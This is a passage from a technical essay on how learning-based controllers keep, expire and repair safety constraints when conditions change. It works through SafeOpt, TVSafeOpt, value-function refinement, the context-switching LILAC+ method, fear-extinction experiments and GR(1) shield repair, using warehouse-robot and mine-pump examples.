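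The proof requires that the safe set never shrink. SafeOpt intersects each new confidence interval with all the earlier ones, so a lower bound can rise but never fall. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) keeps this step in a later algorithm and states that the safe set cannot shrink as a result. If the brakes wear out, 1.0 m/s stays on the list of safe speeds. Berkenkamp and colleagues relax the requirement in a more practical version, but an ordinary Gaussian process still weights a measurement from last year as heavily as one from this morning.

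### How TVSafeOpt ages its evidence

TVSafeOpt, a version of SafeOpt for changing conditions, appeared in September 2024. It begins with a limit on how fast safety can change. Between one step and the next, the margin at any setting may rise or fall by at most $\eta$:

$$|g_t(a)-g_{t-1}(a)|\le\eta$$

If the interval for a setting ran from $l_{t-1}$ to $u_{t-1}$ at the last step, the true margin may since have moved by $\eta$ in either direction. The algorithm therefore widens the old interval at both ends and intersects the result with the interval that the current data give:

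$$[\,l_t,\;u_t\,]=[\,l_{t-1}-\eta,\;\;u_{t-1}+\eta\,]\,\cap\,Q_t$$

It then recalculates the safe set from the new lower bounds and removes any setting whose bound has fallen too far. The Gaussian process also treats two measurements as closely related only if they are near each other in both setting and time, so $Q_t$ itself widens for a setting that the robot hasn't tested lately.

Suppose brake wear can take at most 0.1 m off the robot's margin each week, and last week's interval at 0.5 m/s ran from 0.9 to 1.3 m. Widening it by 0.1 m at each end gives 0.8 to 1.4 m. If this week's data alone give 0.85 to 1.6 m, the intersection is 0.85 to 1.4 m, and the new test has restored half of what the lower bound lost. If they gave 0.2 to 0.6 m, the intervals wouldn't overlap. Then either one of the intervals was wrong or the brakes are wearing faster than the assumed limit, and someone should inspect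 the brakes.

With no informative new data, the lower bound just keeps falling. Starting from 0.9 m, it stands at 0.1 m after eight weeks and reaches zero at the ninth. The permission lapses at that point if the operators insist on some margin to spare, or a week later if they accept a margin of exactly zero. Speeds that had less margin to begin with lapse sooner:

| Weeks since the last test | Lower bound at 0.5 m/s | Lower bound at 0.8 m/s | Lower bound at 1.0 m/s |
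|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 m | 0.60 m | 0.15 m |
| 1 | 0.80 m | 0.50 m | 0.05 m |
| 2 | 0.70 m | 0.40 m | lapsed |
| 6 | 0.30 m | lapsed | lapsed |
| 9 | lapsed | lapsed | lapsed |

After nine weeks the robot no longer has permission to drive at any speed it has tested. It needs a safe fallback, such as standing still, until an engineer establishes a new starting speed.

Evidence of danger ages in the same way. Suppose engineers estimated that the margin at 1.2 m/s was between −0.5 and −0.2 m. After three weeks, the interval has widened to between −0.8 and 0.1 m. The robot can no longer rule out that this speed is safe, but the speed stays forbidden because the lower bound is even further below zero. To get permission, the robot has to test its way up from slower speeds. By contrast, the earlier robot whose estimate of the forklift risk fell as time passed started using the crossing in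 week 16 without any new evidence.

Ageing also gives the robot a reason to retest old settings, which an agent that simply avoids a danger does not have. SafeOpt tests the setting it is least certain about among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. If an algorithm keeps this rule and lets its confidence intervals widen over time, the settings it permitted long ago gradually become the most uncertain, and it tests them again.

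Most earlier methods for handling changing conditions needed someone to supply a known safe decision at every step, whereas TVSafeOpt needs one only at the start. Its developers proved that it stays safe under any change within the assumed limit, but their proof that it finds the best decision applies only when conditions stay constant for a while.

The algorithm also reportedly performed well on synthetic data and in a realistic case study on gas compressors. An algorithm that lets permissions lapse should make fewer mistaken relaxations than SafeOpt when conditions change, but it will be needlessly cautious more often, because some of the permissions it withdraws are still sound. That trade-off would be well worth making at the forklift crossing, where a day of unsafe driving was a thousand times as bad as a day of stopping. SafeOpt might be better for a system whose errors do little harm.

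### Shorter permissions and wider margins

Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, proved that an agent can avoid every violation while its constraints change, as long as they change slowly. In their simplest algorithm, every permission lasts for exactly one round. Let $\delta$ be the most that any margin can change between rounds. In each round, the agent considers only the decisions that had a margin of at least $\delta$ in the previous round, and takes whichever would have performed best. Even if that decision's margin has since shrunk by $\delta$, it is still at least zero, so the decision violates no constraint.

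The agent needs a lot of information for this. After each round it learns what margin every possible decision would have had, whereas the robot measures only the speed it drove at. And the caution has a price. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall from the best safe decision in each round is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{(V_f+V_g)\,T}$$

where $V_f$ limits the total change in the agent's costs and $V_g$ the total change in its constraints. If only the constraints change, by $\delta$ every round, then $V_g=\delta T$ and the limit on the average shortfall per round is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$. Conditions that change a hundred times more slowly reduce it only tenfold. It also doesn't shrink as the agent gains experience. Hamoud and colleagues show that the average shortfall can vanish only if the constraints change less and less over time, so an agent in a steadily changing environment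 has to accept some needless caution for good.

A permission can last longer if its margin is wider. Zarabini, Di Gregorio and Notarstefano (2026), in *Distance-Certified Safe Control in Unknown Environments via Spatio-Temporal Composition of Gaussian Processes*, consider a robot that scans the obstacles around it every 0.12 seconds. Each scan certifies a region as safe for 0.84 seconds and then expires. To justify this, they add to the required distance $d$ the farthest that an obstacle's edge can move in that time:

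$$D=d+\bar v\,\tau=0.45+0.19\times0.84\approx0.61\text{ m}$$

Here $\bar v$ is the obstacles' top speed in meters per second and $\tau$ is the lifetime of the scan. The scan records only scattered points on each obstacle, so the method adds another 0.28 m for the gaps. With a small allowance for approximation, the certified region begins about 0.9 m from the recorded points, twice the distance the robot has to keep. If each scan had to last ten seconds, the allowance for movement alone would be 1.9 m, which might leave no certified space for the robot to move into.

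The controller blends all the unexpired scans, giving each one more weight as it comes in and less as it approaches expiry. A place counts as safe if the weighted average is not negative, which can happen only if at least one of these scans certifies it. One scan's certification is enough to ensure safety because each scan already allows for everything that might have moved since. The simulated robot kept its distance in every run that Zarabini and colleagues report. But they assume that the scans cover the whole outline of every obstacle, that no obstacle breaks the speed limit and that the robot always has some permitted action. A forklift that comes out fast from behind high shelving violates the first two assumptions.

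A permission can also become unsafe because other agents change their behavior. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) studies agents that tune their own settings at the same time. In its setup, an agent that can't see what distant agents have changed treats their effect as change over time and uses a Gaussian process to forecast one step ahead. In a warehouse, for example, a speed that was safe last week may be unsafe now because the other robots have sped up. Designers can partly control this kind of change by limiting how quickly each robot may alter its settings.

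### Changes that enlarge the safe region and changes that shrink it

A moving robot needs to know more than which settings are safe. It has to recognize situations from which it can no longer escape, as a drone does when it flies toward a wall too fast to turn. Engineers encode this in a safety value function. Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance from failure in state $x$, negative if the robot has already failed. The value $h(x)$ is the smallest distance from failure that the robot will ever reach from there if it acts as well as it can against the worst possible disturbances:

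$$h(x)=\min_{\text{disturbances}}\;\max_{\text{actions}}\;\min_{\text{time}}\;\ell(\text{state reached})$$

States with $h(x)\ge0$ form the safe set. A safety filter, which serves the same purpose as a shield, checks each proposed action against $h$ and changes the action as little as possible to keep the robot inside the set.

The usual way to compute $h$ is to work through a grid of all the states, which takes far too long to repeat whenever a box falls over. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects the existing function while the robot is moving. The paper divides changes in the environment into two kinds with very different consequences.

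Some changes enlarge the region that is actually safe, such as when an obstacle is removed, the wind drops or the motors get stronger. The old value function is then more restrictive than necessary, but it remains valid and the robot stays safe during the update. Other changes, such as a new obstacle, stronger wind or weaker motors, shrink the region. The old function may then label dangerous states as safe from the moment of the change, before any sensor has detected it. Hamoud and colleagues mention a similar simplification in work by Hutchinson and Alizadeh, who assume that the set of permitted decisions only grows. Under that assumption, a safe decision stays safe, so permissions never need to expire.

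One of the algorithms from Tonkens and colleagues, SafeAdapt-RefineCBF, handles the two kinds of change in a fixed order. Let $H_k(x)$ be the rate at which the value at $x$ changes if the robot acts as well as possible against the worst disturbance. After a change that may have shrunk the safe region, the algorithm first lowers the function wherever it exceeds the new $\ell$, and then repeats the update

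$$h_{k+1}(x)=h_k(x)+\Delta\,\min\{0,\,H_k(x)\}$$

with a small time step $\Delta$. This can lower values but never raise them, so the safe set can only contract. Once the values settle, every state left in the set is truly safe. The algorithm then switches to

$$h_{k+1}(x)=\min\{\ell(x),\;h_k(x)+\Delta\,H_k(x)\}$$

which lets the set grow again. Tonkens and colleagues prove that in a stable environment this growth never admits an unsafe state.

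A single event can both shrink and expand what is safe, as when managers move the forklift route to the next aisle. Any sign of shrinkage sends the algorithm back to contraction, so the robot would first lose its permission at the new crossing, which is the more urgent change, and only then gain one at the old crossing.

The proof covers the function but doesn't show that the robot stays safe. During contraction, every update reduces the number of states wrongly labeled safe, but the robot may already be in one of them when the change happens. Tonkens and colleagues acknowledge that the filter doesn't guarantee safety in that period. They suggest steering toward the nearest state that is still in the safe set, though this may not work in time.

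They tested the approach on a wheeled robot and a quadcopter. For comparison, they ran the same controllers without letting them observe what had changed:

| Test | With updates from the environment | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| A block falls across the wheeled robot's path | Backs up and reaches its goal, with consistent results over 5 trials | Drives into the block |
| A hanging obstacle comes into the quadcopter's view | Avoids it in 10 of 10 trials | Hits it in 10 of 10 |
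| A fan blows across a narrow passage | Gets through in 9 of 10 trials | Fails in 10 of 10 |

In the fan test, the safe set grew from a small region around the starting point, shrank a little when the wind appeared, and then grew again. Uneven wind may have caused the single failure.

These trials were easier than ordinary operation. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robots precisely, and the researchers simulated the obstacle and wind sensors. They had also estimated limits on the wind's strength at each fan speed in advance, so the quadcopter was reacting to wind that had already been measured. The method needs an accurate model of how the robot moves, and the researchers have run it live only on systems whose state can be described with four numbers.

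Update speed also matters. The controllers acted 50 times a second, but the value function updated only two to five times a second and took up to two seconds to settle after the hidden obstacle appeared. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers two meters in that time. The quadcopter in that test also treated any space it couldn't see as empty. It still avoided the obstacle because the obstacle came into view early enough, which the high shelving at the forklift crossing prevents. In a separate simulation, Tonkens and colleagues made unseen space off-limits. The simulated quadcopter added each newly visible area to its safe set and found a way over an obstacle, while a controller with a fixed emergency maneuver stayed safe but got stuck.

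Another simulation suggests that approving relaxations one at a time can be unsafe. Tonkens and colleagues gave a robot a valid value function for each of two obstacles and enforced both together. The combination labeled an unsafe region between the obstacles as safe, because the maneuver that avoids one can lead into the other. Recomputing from scratch was too slow to prevent collisions. A faster algorithm, HJ-Patch, corrected only the states near the edge of the safe set and succeeded in 9 of 10 runs on an ordinary processor. However, HJ-Patch can only remove permissions, so a robot that used nothing else would become increasingly cautious as obstacles came and went.

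### What the guarantees depend on

These methods come closer than any others so far to relaxing a constraint deliberately and with a guarantee. The weakest part of the guarantee is usually the assumed limit on how fast conditions change. Suppose the engineers assume that wear reduces the robot's margin by 0.1 m a week, but the true rate is 0.2 m a week. If the true margin at 0.5 m/s starts at 0.9 m, it is gone after four and a half weeks. The permission lasts nine weeks, so for the second half of that time the robot is allowed to travel at a speed at which it hits the shelf.

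A generous limit avoids this, but it makes permissions expire sooner. If the margin could fall by 0.9 m in a single week, every permission in the table would lapse within the week. Hamoud and colleagues note that a large, abrupt change may make safety impossible to guarantee. Engineers can take a plausible limit on the rate of brake wear from the manufacturer's data, but the forklift route has no such limit, because the managers can reopen it overnight. The robot also can't safely infer a limit from periods when little changed, because they are weak evidence of how fast things can change.

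The robot also needs known safe points close to any setting it tries. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists an initial safe set among the key assumptions of this family of methods. According to *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), an algorithm that starts from a poor set with cautious settings may never get beyond it. Even a good initial set doesn't let the algorithm reach every safe setting. Suppose a robot carrying bottles is steady below 1.0 m/s, shakes its load loose between 1.1 and 1.3 m/s, and is steady again above that. SafeOpt will never find the faster safe range, because it would have to pass through the dangerous one.

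The forklift crossing is an even harder case, because there are few intermediate steps between stopping and not stopping. The robot could creep through and speed up slightly each week, but a trip on which no forklift comes doesn't show how much room there would have been if one had. The robot can measure its margin in front of a shelf on every run, but for hazards that are usually absent, it still needs something like the camera.

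Designers can sometimes avoid having to renew a permission by changing what the constraint refers to. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that if obstacles never stop moving, a computation may have no permanent value function to converge to. One of its methods therefore describes the robot's position relative to the obstacle, so the states that count as a collision stay the same wherever the obstacle goes. Similarly, a rule to keep a certain distance from any forklift still works when the forklifts change routes, unlike a rule to stop at one particular crossing. The distance rule does require the robot to detect forklifts in time.

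## Constraints that switch with the recognised context

When an animal loses its fear of a sound that no longer leads to a shock, the fear often comes back if the animal hears the sound somewhere else, an effect psychologists call renewal. In *Central amygdala micro-circuits mediate fear extinction*, mice learned to fear a sound in one setting, and the fear then faded in another. A week later, four of them froze 73.0% of the time when they heard the sound in the first setting, but 32.5% in the second. Faded fear can also return after a few uneventful weeks or a single new shock.

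A learner that keeps one estimate per signal, as the robot with the detour kept one number per route, would not behave like this. Harmless experience with a signal would raise its estimate, and the estimate would still be raised when it next met the signal, whatever the context. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) describes the psychologist Bouton's explanation, in which the animal keeps the old memory and stores a new one beside it, and the context determines which one it acts on.

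Designers can build agents the same way. The agent keeps every constraint but applies each one only when it recognizes the conditions that call for it. If the forklifts come back, the robot's old caution should come back too, whereas a therapist would treat the return of a patient's fear as a relapse.

### When new experience overwrites an old fear

Gershman and colleagues proposed a theory of when an animal stores a new memory and when it changes an old one. In this theory, animals group experiences by the hidden cause (the "latent cause") that seems to have produced them. If an animal has been getting shocks and they stop suddenly, the surprise leads it to infer a new cause, and the old memory stays as it was. If the shocks die away slowly, the change is not surprising enough to suggest a new cause, so the harmless experiences weaken the old memory.

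To test this, they played rats three tones that each ended in a shock, and 24 more tones the next day. One group received no shocks on the second day. Another received five, with longer and longer gaps between them, and a third received five with the gaps mostly getting shorter. The last nine tones were harmless for every group. The table gives the share of time the rats spent frozen during the tone, in one experiment that tested them a month later and another that tested them after two reminder shocks:

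| How the shocks ended | End of training | A month later | End of training | After two reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenly | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Less and less often | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| More and more often, then not at all | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

The reminder shocks brought back much less fear in the rats whose shocks had tapered off than in those whose shocks had stopped suddenly. The difference after a month was smaller, and the tapered group had frozen more than the other group on the day after training. In *Corrigendum*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) removed one rat that they had included by mistake, and the main result held.

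Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, found a similar effect when they made the shocks weaker each day instead of less frequent. The same weak shocks in a scrambled order did not help. The advantage also disappeared or reversed when they weakened the shocks in a different chamber, or began doing so three weeks after the original shocks. The animals seem to use place and time as well as surprise to decide whether they are in a new situation.

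If an artificial agent also uses surprise to tell contexts apart, slow changes are the most likely to erase its constraints. When a forklift route closes overnight, a robot treats the quiet crossing as a new context and keeps its memory of the busy one. But if the traffic thins out over a year, the robot may keep updating that memory until it contains no forklifts, and then the robot has no dangerous context to return to. Labeling errors can do the same damage, because a robot that files quiet days under "forklifts running" learns that running forklifts are harmless. Designers can prevent this by storing the constraint where further learning can't alter it.

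### How LILAC+ chooses its constraints

Tomashevskiy's LILAC+ is a detailed proposal for switching constraints by context. At each step, a detector estimates the current context $\hat\kappa_t$ from the agent's recent history, and a forecaster predicts the context up to $H$ steps ahead. In Tomashevskiy's driving task, the context consists of traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise. The forecaster counts how often each context has followed each of the others, and is biased toward predicting that the current context will continue.

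LILAC+ builds three constraints from this information. One of them, the context-based constraint, sets numerical limits, such as the minimum gap to the car in front. A car might have to keep a long gap in dense traffic and a shorter one when the traffic thins. The long gap applies again as soon as the system detects dense traffic, so nobody has to relearn or rewrite it.

The adaptation-speed constraint covers changes that may come faster than the agent can adjust. LILAC+ divides the predicted change in context by the time available, and compares the result with the fastest change the agent is thought to be able to handle:

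$$v_t^{\text{req}}=\frac{1}{H}\,\Delta(\hat\kappa_{t+H},\hat\kappa_t),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{v_t^{\text{req}}}{v_t^{\text{cap}}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how different two contexts are, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the robot forecasts that traffic will rise from two forklifts an hour to eight over the next two hours. The required speed is then a rise of three forklifts an hour, each hour. If the robot can keep up with a rise of only two, $\rho_t$ is 1.5. LILAC+ tightens its limits before the change arrives whenever $\rho_t$ is above 1.

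The third constraint turns a long-run safety budget into a limit on the next action. Let $B_t$ be the safety cost the agent may still incur and $N_t$ the number of steps left. Apart from another tiny number that prevents division by zero, the limit is

$$\text{limit on the next action}=\frac{B_t}{N_t\,k_t},\qquad\text{where}\quad k_t=1+\beta\,\max(\rho_t-1,\;0)+\alpha R_t$$

Dividing $B_t$ by $N_t$ splits the remaining budget into equal shares. The factor $k_t$ reduces each share when the predicted risk $R_t$ is high or the change is too fast. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of this reduction.

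Suppose the robot has a budget of 10 points for 100 crossings. Driving through at full speed costs 0.2 points, slowing down costs 0.05 and stopping costs nothing. Let $\alpha$ be 1 and $\beta$ be 2. With 40 crossings left, the limit could take any of these values:

| Situation | Points left | $R_t$ | $\rho_t$ | Limit per crossing | Fastest permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle quiet, spending on schedule | 4 | 0 | below 1 | 0.10 | Slow down |
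| Heavy traffic forecast, spending on schedule | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.033 | Stop |
| Aisle quiet, robot has overspent | 1 | 0 | below 1 | 0.025 | Stop |
| Aisle quiet, robot has always stopped | 10 | 0 | below 1 | 0.25 | Full speed |

The top two rows show the intended switching, in which the robot must stop fully when heavy traffic is coming and only slow down when it isn't. The other two rows result from how the budget is tracked. A robot that has exceeded its budget must stop even in a quiet aisle, which may be needlessly cautious. One that has stopped 60 times is allowed to drive through at full speed, although its stops are no evidence that the forklifts have gone. If it never used any of its budget, all of it would be available for the last crossing.

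LILAC+ reduces this problem by permitting an action only if it satisfies all three constraints. Even with a saved-up budget, the agent can't go at full speed while the context-based constraint forbids it. If the agent proposes a forbidden action, LILAC+ substitutes a permitted one or a cautious fallback.

### The highway-merging test

Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on a simulated car merging onto a highway while the traffic, the other drivers' behavior and the sensor noise changed. The main comparison used the strongest changes. It covered 30 runs from 10 random seeds, which are different starting points for the simulation's random numbers:

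| Method | Average violations | Average reward | Clearance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 | 1,857 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 | 2,024 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 | 1,913 |

The fixed constraints prevented 97% of the violations, and LILAC+ prevented two thirds of those that remained. But LILAC+ earned 8% less reward than the fixed constraints. If it had mainly been removing restrictions that were no longer needed, the car should have earned more. The car did keep less distance from other cars than under the fixed constraints, so LILAC+ may have relaxed something at times, but this did not increase the reward. The test is therefore evidence that LILAC+ can tighten constraints when danger rises, but not that it removes needless caution.

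The test also left out the hardest part of the problem, which is recognising the context. The detector read the current context directly from the simulator, along with recent safety events. This is as if the managers told the warehouse robot about every change of route as it happened. Tomashevskiy states that the method's safety depends on accurate recognition, but this experiment could not measure how often recognition would fail.

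### Budgets, recovery and forecasts

Three 2026 companion papers by Tomashevskiy develop parts of this design. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* uses the budget without the rest of LILAC+. It divides the remaining budget by the remaining steps, then reduces the result when traffic is dense or differs sharply from its recent average. The total cost can't exceed the budget, provided the agent estimates each action's cost correctly and always has an action with a low enough cost.

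Across four driving tasks, this method cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The only comparison was with an unshielded agent, so the result does not show whether adjusting the limit works better than keeping it fixed. On the merging task, under the strongest changes, the rate fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%. The unshielded agent collided in 10% of cases on this task when nothing changed, so the "strongest" changes apparently made the task easier.

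*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) develops the adaptation-speed constraint. A neural network now infers the context from recent states, actions and outcomes, whereas the agent previously read it from the simulator. The designers estimate the agent's capacity to adapt from its training record. They collect the changes after which violations soon fell to a tolerable level and choose a cautious value from the sizes of those changes.

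That calculation uses only the recoveries. If the agent recovered from 10 large changes and failed to recover from 90 others of the same size, only the 10 recoveries would count toward its capacity. LILAC+ has a similar weakness. It bases capacity on the largest recent change that the agent handled without its fallback, so one lucky recovery could make the agent overconfident.

The experiment compared an ordinary agent with three versions that used the adaptation signal to change the agent's rewards, block its actions, or do both. The version that did both had the fewest violations in the thousand steps after a change, at 4.4% of steps compared with 6.9% for the ordinary agent. Later on, blocking alone had a lower violation rate than doing both, at 3.1% compared with 4.0%. It also had the lowest peak.

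These figures are little help in judging recovery, though. The context had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each thousand-step window contained about 500 further changes. The ordinary agent's violation rate was almost the same in the early and late windows, as one would expect if neither window isolated the effect of any one change. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the figures do not show recovery from a single change. The paper also lacks a full analysis of task performance, so we don't know how much the extra caution reduced it.

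*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that switching constraints can reduce needless caution. Its method also infers the context from experience and forecasts it, but uses past forecasting errors to draw a region around the forecast that should contain the true context with a chosen probability, rather than relying on the forecast alone. It then makes a pessimistic prediction of the car's clearance, and permits a maneuver only if the clearance is sufficient for every context it checks in that region.

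Tomashevskiy added the parts one at a time on the merging task, with a 30% chance that the context would change between episodes:

| Version | Collision rate | Reward | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 17.52% | 10.47 | 19.36 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 | 27.52 |
| Constraint based on the inferred context | 2.74% | 10.91 | 16.33 |
| The same, with forecasts | 2.03% | 10.51 | 15.75 |
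| The same, with allowance for forecasting errors | 0.21% | 11.73 | 13.78 |

Here the full method was safer than the fixed constraint and earned more reward, even though it drove closer to other cars, as one would expect if the fixed constraint had been too strict in some conditions and too loose in others. Forecasting alone contributed little. Most of the improvement came from recognizing the context and allowing for mistakes in doing so.

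The result still needs confirmation. Each learning algorithm was run with only three random seeds, and a better-tuned fixed constraint might have narrowed the gap. The summary of results by road layout also seems to swap the labels for merging and highway. For merging, it gives average collision rates of 14.76% without the method and 1.88% with it, but the detailed merging results average 11.76% and 0.34%, the figures it lists for highway. Either way, collisions fell by at least 87% on every layout.

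The method comes with a guarantee that the car will keep its required clearance over the next $n$ steps with probability at least

$$1-\alpha-nq$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the chance that the true context lies outside the region, and $q$ is the chance that the clearance on any one step is worse than the pessimistic prediction. With $\alpha$ at 5%, $q$ at 1% and ten steps, the chance of avoiding a violation is at least 85%. Over a hundred steps, the upper limit on the chance of a violation exceeds 100%, so the formula provides no guarantee. The robot at the crossing needs a risk below one in a million. To make $\alpha$ that small, the designers would need about a million past episodes to calibrate the region.

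### An unfamiliar context

A robot that chooses among known contexts may encounter a situation that none of them fits. If its only contexts are "forklifts running" and "route closed", and automatic carts replace the forklifts, it will pick "route closed" and suspend a stopping rule it still needs.

Animals tend to err toward caution. According to *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, when an animal meets the old signal in a new place, where it can't tell whether the signal is dangerous, the memory of the threat tends to prevail. A robot could follow the same rule if its detector could reject every known context, for instance when none of them predicts the sensor readings. It would then keep stopping at the crossing until it had evidence about the carts, but it would also be needlessly cautious whenever it met something new and harmless.

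Applying the strictest constraint isn't always a safe default, however, as the example of the car held to 40 miles per hour on a highway shows. Tomashevskiy's survey describes a method by Chen and colleagues that partly protects against failures in inferring the context. It checks the predicted outcome of an action with a model that uses the inferred context, and again with one that ignores it. The second check helps only if its model is reasonably accurate in the unfamiliar conditions.

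### Mistaking a dangerous context for a safe one

Even when every context is familiar, a very accurate detector may not be accurate enough. Suppose it correctly identifies whether a forklift route is open or closed 99% of the time, and the route is open 98% of the time. In 10,000 readings, it will correctly report a closed route about 198 times and wrongly report an open route as closed about 98 times. So when it reports that the route has closed, there is a 33% chance that forklifts are still running.

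In the earlier calculation, the robot could skip the stop only if that chance was below 1 in 1,000. A robot that trusted a single reading would take about 330 times the acceptable risk. Three "closed" readings in a row would be enough if their errors were independent, but a camera with a dirty lens will probably make the same mistake three times.

Requiring an action to be safe in every plausible context, as the forecast method does, is a better rule for the robot than acting on the most probable context, which would suspend the stop as soon as "closed" became slightly more likely than "open". "Plausible" needs a careful definition, though, because a region that contains the true context 95% of the time can leave out a dangerous one that has a 1% chance of being true.

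### A change too fast to track

The adaptation-speed constraint should protect the agent when its environment changes faster than it can adjust, but only if the forecaster predicts the change. LILAC+ forecasts the most likely sequence of contexts, so if a closed route has a 1% chance of reopening each week, it always predicts that the route will stay closed. The required speed of adaptation is then zero, and the constraint doesn't tighten. The constraint can prepare the robot for a gradual or regular increase in traffic, such as the morning rush, but not for a rare and sudden reopening.

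The robot will therefore sometimes meet the first returning forklift without stopping. In the earlier example, it makes 200 crossings a day, and one in 1,000 would end in a collision if it didn't stop. If 48 forklifts pass each day, each has about a 0.42% chance of hitting it. At 50,000 euros per collision, the first forklift after each reopening costs 208 euros on average, even if the robot resumes stopping as soon as it sees that forklift. Skipping the stops saves 10 euros a day, so a closure must last about 21 days to make up that loss. If the route usually closes for only two weeks, the robot should keep stopping throughout, however well it recognizes the closure. If the managers announce each reopening in advance, the robot can resume stopping before the first forklift arrives, and even short suspensions are worthwhile.

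A constraint can also go out of date while it is suspended. Suppose the robot used to wait three seconds at the crossing, which was long enough for the old forklifts to come into view. If the company reopens the route with quieter, faster vehicles, the robot may correctly detect that traffic has returned but restore a wait that is now too short. A suspended constraint should therefore return with a wider margin until the robot has measured the new traffic.

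## Repairing formal rules when their assumptions fail

A constraint is easier to review if the people who write it also record what they assumed about the environment. Assume-guarantee specifications include both, in the form "if the environment behaves like this, the system guarantees that". For the warehouse robot, one might be "if forklifts cross only at the marked crossing, the robot never enters a forklift's path".

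Jackson and Zave's turnstile also depended on facts of this kind, but somebody had to inspect the lock to find out that one had failed. If the assumption is part of the specification, software can compare it with the sensor readings. A forklift in the next aisle breaks the assumption as soon as a camera records it, even if the robot is nowhere near, which gives a definite reason to review the constraint. *INPROVF* (2025), which presents a method for repairing robot controllers with language models, defines a violation using only the state of the surroundings, the state of the robot, and a next state of the surroundings that an assumption rules out.

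Logic counts an if-then statement as true whenever its first half is false. Once a forklift has appeared in the wrong aisle, the robot therefore satisfies its specification whatever it does. Someone or something then has to replace the specification to constrain the robot again.

### Computing a shield from a specification

In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) automate that replacement. They write their specifications in GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1), a restricted form of temporal logic that keeps the computation manageable. For unrestricted temporal logic, the time to compute a controller grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification.

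The computation treats the problem as a game between the environment and the controller. At each step the environment moves first, in any way the assumptions allow, and the controller responds. A state belongs to the "winning region" if the controller can keep meeting its guarantees from there, whatever permitted moves the environment makes. The shield allows any action that keeps the system inside the winning region and replaces the others. If the initial state is outside the winning region, the specification is "unrealizable" and no shield can enforce it.

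The delivery drone's shield came from a similar computation, with the wind as the opponent. In GR(1), the opponent is the environment, and the assumptions specify which moves it can make. Weakening an assumption gives the environment more moves, so the winning region can shrink and the shield can become stricter. Weakening a guarantee requires less of the controller and can make the shield more permissive. A repair may weaken both assumptions and guarantees.

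### The mine pump

Georgescu and colleagues use a standard example, a controller for a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. Running the pump when methane is present could cause an explosion. The controller has two guarantees:

$$\Box(\text{high water}\rightarrow\bigcirc\,\text{pump on})\qquad\qquad\Box(\text{methane}\rightarrow\bigcirc\,\text{pump off})$$

The box means "at every step" and the circle means "at the next step". The engineers also make two assumptions. Two steps of pumping bring the water below the danger level, and high water and methane never occur together:

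$$\Box\,\neg(\text{high water}\wedge\text{methane})$$

As long as this holds, the two guarantees never conflict. When neither danger is present, the shield lets the agent choose whether to pump, so the agent can learn to pump early while electricity is cheap.

Then high water and methane occur together. One guarantee requires the pump to be on at the next step and the other requires it to be off, so no action satisfies both. A monitor detects the broken assumption and the system pauses the agent. The repair program first weakens the assumption, in this case by deleting it. A solver then plays the game again and finds that the controller can no longer win. It returns a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation, such as letting the water rise while methane is present. A learning program uses the counter-strategy to search for a weaker guarantee, which may take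 several rounds. The high-water rule becomes

$$\Box\big((\text{high water}\wedge\neg\text{methane})\rightarrow\bigcirc\,\text{pump on}\big)$$

and the methane rule stays as it was. The solver computes a new shield from the repaired specification, and the agent resumes.

The pause can itself be dangerous, because the pump must be either on or off while the agent waits. Georgescu and colleagues warn that the search can become slow when specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

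An extended version also required that high water always be cleared eventually. The solver rejected this requirement because methane might stay forever, and the pump could then never run. The extended version therefore had to assume that methane will always eventually be absent for two steps in a row. The solver's rejection exposed a dependence that might otherwise have stayed hidden in the controller. But no monitor can detect that this assumption has failed, because the methane might still clear no matter how long it has lasted. A monitor can only warn after a long wait.

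### Tests on the mine pump and Seaquest

The agents trained in a simulated mine where high water and methane never coincided, and Georgescu and colleagues then evaluated them in one where the two sometimes did. Rewards are negative because they sum penalties for pumping, switching the pump and high water. DQN is a deep Q-network. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO both limit average safety costs.

| Controller or agent | Reward in training | Reward after the assumption failed | Success after the assumption failed |
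|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | −850 | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | −828 | −1,018 | 100% |
| DQN without a shield | −883 | −672 | 0% |
| DQN with a static shield | −807 | −747 | 0% |
| DQN with the self-repairing shield | −807 | −765 | 100% |
| CPO | −845 | −780 | 1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −755 | −691 | 1% |

Only the self-repairing shield let a learning agent follow the rules after the change, with little or no loss of reward compared with the static shield. The static shield enforced both original rules where it could and let the agent decide when they conflicted. In those conflicts, the agent chose to run the pump when methane was present, because its reward penalized high water but not explosions.

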